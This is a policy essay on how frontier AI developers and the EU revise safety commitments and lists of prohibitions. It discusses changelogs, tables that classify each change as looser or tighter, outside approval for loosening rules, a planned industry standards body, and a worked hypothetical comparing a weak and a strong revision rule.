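In the entry for version 3.3, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This gives a reason for the change but not the old threshold or whether the new one is easier or harder to meet, although the revision altered the attacker, the model's contribution, the size of the harm and the baseline. In the entry for version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that at least 200 employees must now receive unredacted Risk Reports, "rather than" all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate so widely. This entry includes both the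 old rule and the new one, so a reader can tell how the requirement changed as well as why.

Both entries seem specific enough for a law that requires only a justification. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy of version 3.3, where readers could find the change with some effort, but California's rule did not require that copy.

Comparing versions is harder when the old text is gone. Zhu had to take 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three other known versions. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the descriptions of those.

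Zhu therefore proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Applied to four of the five changes in Anthropic's version 3.4, the list might look like this:

| Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| All staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees see them | Looser |
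| Reports had to include very recent developments | Reports may stop up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
| No duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Tighter |
| Unclear whether steady AI progress could meet the threshold for automated research | Steady progress does not meet it | Looser |

Such a list would be manageable even for a complete rewrite. At 50 words each, the 86 material changes in version 3.0 would take about 4,300 words.

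The main difficulty is that the table's most important column, the classification of each change, would be filled in by a developer with an interest in the answer. Anthropic could reasonably label the change in the last row a clarification, since the old text was ambiguous. A developer might also bury important changes among trivial ones. Zhu notes that a marked-up copy would satisfy the duty mechanically, yet it shows every edit without showing which are material or whether they loosen or tighten the prohibitions. The best format would probably be the table and a marked-up copy together, with a "disputed" label for changes that staff or an outside reviewer classify differently from the company.

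METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, presents two versions of its text side by side and marks which passages come from the EU Code, which from Californian law and which from neither. If a developer deletes a sentence, readers can then see whether it was a voluntary promise or a legal requirement.

A list would also help auditors, because an auditor who checks a company against its current framework takes every earlier weakening of it as given. This could soon matter in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

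### How the EU changes its own list of bans

Legislators also have to decide how a list of prohibitions can be revised. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether that list needs amending and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission cannot change the list by itself, because amending Article 5 requires new legislation.

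The first addition, made in 2026, bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude ones. The yearly review alone did not produce it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission left the ban out of its November 2025 proposal to amend the act, and the Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026. Parliament adopted the amended text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The ban has applied since 2 December, about nine months after legislators first proposed it. A company can revise its framework much faster, but the EU's process let several bodies propose a ban, so the list did not depend on the reviewer noticing the problem.

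The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) resembles the conditional prohibitions in safety frameworks. A provider may not put a system on the market whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider also may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material, unless the system has adequate safeguards. Anyone who uses a system to make such material also breaks the ban, even if the system itself is lawful. According to the preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved.

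The ban is defined by a result, so it still applies when images are generated by a new method. Providers must also keep their safeguards up to the state of the art and respond when they learn that users are circumventing them. Legislators therefore won't need to amend the list for each new technique. However, safeguards only have to withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", so a provider may not be responsible when somebody retrains an open model to produce the banned images. The person who retrains and uses the model would still be responsible.

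The broad wording leaves companies with some uncertainty. They face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

The same regulation also loosened the AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months and weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Anyone can find these changes, because an amending law has to set out the new wording article by article. Its preamble also gives the reasons for them. European legislators already do what Zhu wants developers to do.

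The AI Act sets conditions for loosening its list of high-risk systems, though not its list of bans. The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. These conditions come close to requiring that the danger itself has changed. A developer could copy them into its framework almost word for word.

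### Making commitments harder to loosen

*Fixed review dates* make it harder for a company to forget a list or avoid looking at it, but they are a poor defence against new techniques. With annual reviews, the average delay between a technique appearing at a random time and the next review is six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published the system card for GPT-6.2 less than 11 weeks apart, so whole generations of models can be released and replaced between reviews. A developer also needs certain events to trigger a review, such as a serious incident or the publication of a method that greatly improves results.

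Fixed dates would be more useful for limiting when a company can loosen its rules. If a company could weaken a threshold only at a scheduled review, it could not do so a week before a model had to meet it. The company could still tighten thresholds at any time.

Requiring *outside approval* for loosening would go further. Anthropic could make a small edit to require the trust's consent, instead of its advice, for any change that weakens a commitment. A regulator could also hold this approval power, with more authority.

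If loosening a framework required outside approval, someone would first have to decide which changes count as loosening. This is often hard to judge, as it was when Anthropic removed its effective-compute trigger. An outside panel might also block sensible corrections or take months to approve them. A more serious problem is that developers would promise less, because a company that cannot easily withdraw a commitment has a reason to write a vague one. Outside approval therefore probably works best when the law also sets a minimum that every framework must contain.

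Approval of revisions might matter less if an outside regulator controlled releases. The MONITOR Act, one of three bills before the US Congress that Hashim and colleagues describe, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then apply its own standard to each model, whatever the company's framework said. But a model can also do harm during training and internal use, so the company's rules would still matter before release.

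*Naming evidence in advance* means that a developer states, when it sets a threshold, what findings would justify moving it. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the threshold for models that can copy themselves. The company wrote in its changelog that it now believed such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require level 3 protections, but it did not identify the evidence that changed its mind. If it had written in 2023 that it would drop the threshold once, for example, security teams could reliably find and remove escaped copies within a day, readers could have checked whether that had happened.

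Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". It could do the same for its thresholds.

Nobody can name all the relevant evidence beforehand, and what is left out may include the best reason for a change. A developer could also choose conditions that it expects to meet soon. So the named evidence should not be the only permitted ground for a change. Naming evidence is still useful because a developer with a different reason would have to admit that it had not named that reason beforehand.

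### The standards body planned for 2027

Some of these rules would be easier to adopt if rivals adopted them together. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

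SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) adds that it would define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. As part of that work, SAFA could set a common revision rule, with a shared definition of a material change and a shared format for listing changes.

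Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's founders are using FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers, as their model. FINRA must file changes to its rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and mark what it has added and deleted. The commission publishes the changes for comment and can reject or suspend them. SAFA would start without government oversight because plans for a public-private body stalled, so it would lack the part of the FINRA model that stops the industry from quietly loosening its own rules.

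SAFA's membership is also unsettled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has a similar worry. After Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards, Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)).

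That objection is much stronger against an agreement to delay models, which restricts what customers can buy, than against an agreement to publish lists of changes, which mainly gives customers and rivals more information. SAFA could sensibly begin with the agreement to publish.

Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, and conceded that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

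### One new technique under two rules

Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Researchers then publish a method for organising AI agents to enter networks through leaked passwords and badly configured accounts. With this method, the developer's newest model shuts down a simulated hospital network in 20% of attempts, up from 1%. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 5% to 67%. The model has exploited no unknown flaw, so the ban doesn't cover it.

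Here is how a weak and a strong revision rule might differ:

| Part | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A review every January | The same, plus a review within 14 days if anyone shows that a new method makes a listed harm much more likely |
| Who decides | The chief executive | The chief executive can tighten alone; loosening also needs an outside panel |
| Notice | Within 30 days after the change | At once for tightening; 60 days in advance for loosening |
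| Explanation | A justification | Every change, with old text, new text, direction and reason |

Under the weak rule, nothing happens in February. The company tests the model's ability to find unknown software flaws, concludes that it falls short of the threshold, and releases it in March. The following January, staff propose adding password attacks to the list. By then several rivals sell models with the same ability, and the chief executive decides to monitor the danger instead of banning it. In the same revision, the company narrows its existing ban from all widely used software to "hardened" software. It publishes the new framework in February, explaining that it has updated its section on cyberattacks to reflect how agents now work. This is true, but a reader would not guess from it that the company had considered a wider ban, rejected it and narrowed the old one.

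Under the strong rule, an outside tester reports the method to the company on 10 February. The company has until 24 February to repeat the test. It confirms the result, and the chief executive extends the ban that day to any model that can shut down a hospital's network by any method. The company delays the March release until it has safeguards that work against the new attack.

In June the company asks to narrow the ban on exploiting unknown flaws. It must now label the change a loosening and give 60 days' notice. When the company set the threshold, it wrote that it would consider narrowing the ban if hospitals and other critical services could fix newly discovered flaws within a week. The panel asks for evidence that they can, and finds that large hospitals can but small ones can't. The panel then either refuses the change or approves it only for kinds of software that small hospitals don't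 use.

The strong rule has drawbacks. Researchers publish new methods constantly, and many look more impressive in a paper than in use. If ten a year each set off a two-week review, the company would spend 20 weeks a year reviewing, so it would need to ignore methods below a minimum success rate. The rule also depends on somebody trying the technique. And if the company had already published the model's weights, it could tighten its framework in February but could not recall the copies.

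The strong rule must also cover changes to itself. Otherwise, the company could remove the panel's role in one revision, with only the chief executive's approval, and then narrow the ban in the next.
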